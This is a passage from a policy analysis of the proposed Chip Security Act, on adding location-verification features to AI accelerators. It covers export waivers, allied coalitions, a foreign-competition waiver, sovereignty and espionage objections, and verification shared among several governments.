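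Burga would offer easier exports only to allied and neutral countries, because a state such as China would have the resources to break the feature. His detailed proposal depends on country limits and a volume exemption that BIS has since withdrawn. But BIS could instead offer to waive the licence requirement of November 2026, which covers Malaysia and four other countries, for any certified accelerator, American or Korean. FuriosaAI could then ship a certified chip at once, while a competitor with an uncertified chip waited for a licence.

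The offer is worth less in countries where nobody needs a licence. There, the United States would have to use its own market or its alliances. The government could limit its purchases of computing power to providers whose accelerators had the feature. It could also use Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains that the State Department launched in December 2025. Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel were among the first members, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India had joined by February 2026. The coalition covers most of the allied designers and several large buyers. But it rests on a political declaration that creates no duty to build anything into a chip, so members would have to negotiate one.

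Buyers in the Gulf have already accepted security conditions in return for chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. If each chip equals a B300, the two allocations total about 177,000 H100 equivalents, more than a training run the size of Grok 4's would need. The US government could ask such buyers to demand the same hardware governance feature from every supplier, which would give Rebellions a commercial reason to add it.

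### The foreign-competition waiver

The June text of the Chip Security Act includes a waiver in case foreign chips without the feature start to win customers. Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce would compare the competitiveness of foreign and American accelerators every year. Before using the waiver, it would have to find both that the mechanisms harmed competitiveness and national security and that its other export powers had not dealt adequately with a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips that the act does not cover.

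The condition about foreign chips effectively requires Commerce to try to bind foreign designers before it exempts American ones. If FuriosaAI were taking sales from Nvidia in Malaysia, Commerce would first have to consider using the foreign direct product rule against FuriosaAI. Commerce could let Nvidia drop the feature only if that failed.

The amendment does not define "sufficient volume" or specify whether Commerce should measure it in chips, computing capacity or lost sales. It also does not define a foreign chip, so it is unclear whether Gaudi 3 counts as one, since an Israeli team designed it for an American company and TSMC made it in Taiwan. By any measure, allied designers are far from the threshold. FuriosaAI's first 4,000 cards equal about 0.004% of the capacity that designers were on course to sell in 2026. Only Chinese designers could plausibly supply enough chips today, and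 the coalition probably cannot include them, because neither an American licence nor an allied certificate is likely to persuade them to add the feature.

Lobbying over the waiver could weaken the regime. Vendors that disliked the rule would have a reason to exaggerate foreign competition. The requirement to send Congress a quantitative analysis should make exaggeration harder, though the vendors would supply much of the data.

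### Foreign objections and possible replies

American control over a sale between a Korean company and a Malaysian one will raise questions of sovereignty. Other countries can also copy the method. In October 2025 China announced that it would require licences for some foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths by value, though it suspended the rule a month later. Each time the United States extends its own rule, it has a harder time objecting to a Chinese version. If an ally passed its own law, its companies would answer to their own government. This is the best reply to the sovereignty objection and a good reason to negotiate with allies before extending the American rule.

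China objects to the whole package of bills. In July 2026 its embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and told the United States to stop "weaponising" trade (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bills are meant to limit China's access to chips, so it would probably oppose almost any version of them. Its complaints are therefore weak evidence about what allies would accept.

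Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that mandatory tracking would discourage export deals and cause American companies to lose markets to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Burga sees a similar risk in blanket export bans, which can lead foreign manufacturers to redesign their products to avoid American components.

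US export rules have pushed a foreign supplier away from American parts before. After the United States put commercial satellites under its arms export rules in 1999, the European company Thales Alenia Space marketed satellites that it said had no restricted American parts, and China launched several. Avoiding American technology in an accelerator would be much harder, because the designer would have to leave TSMC and Samsung and give up the leading design software. The greater risk is that a foreign buyer chooses a chip that the rule doesn't cover from a designer in an allied country. Binding allied designers to the rule would remove that option.

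Fears of espionage have a firmer historical basis. For decades the CIA secretly co-owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 governments. A foreign ministry that remembers this will not accept a promise that a location feature does nothing else. The ministry could inspect an open design such as Caliptra, compile the firmware itself and check that the result matched the version on its chips, but it would still need evidence about the manufactured hardware.

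A coalition could also have agencies outside the United States do the verification. A Korean agency could run landmark servers for Korean data centres, keep the detailed records in Korea and tell BIS only which chips had failed the check. The June text leaves room for this because Commerce would have to explain how its rule applies in countries with data localisation or privacy laws and be flexible where those laws require it. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent, where the European agency Euratom keeps its own accounts of nuclear material and the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies them.

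Washington would then have to trust Seoul to report a diversion by a Korean company. For chips in a third country, the coalition could avoid relying on any one government. Suppose the United States, South Korea and Malaysia each ran a landmark near Kuala Lumpur, and a chip passed if at least two of the three received a signed reply from it quickly enough. No government acting alone could pass a chip that had gone to China, or fail a correctly located one by withholding its result. Two governments could still collude, and the chip's signing key would have to be secure against all three. The extra landmarks would roughly triple the landmark cost, which is small compared with the price of the chips.
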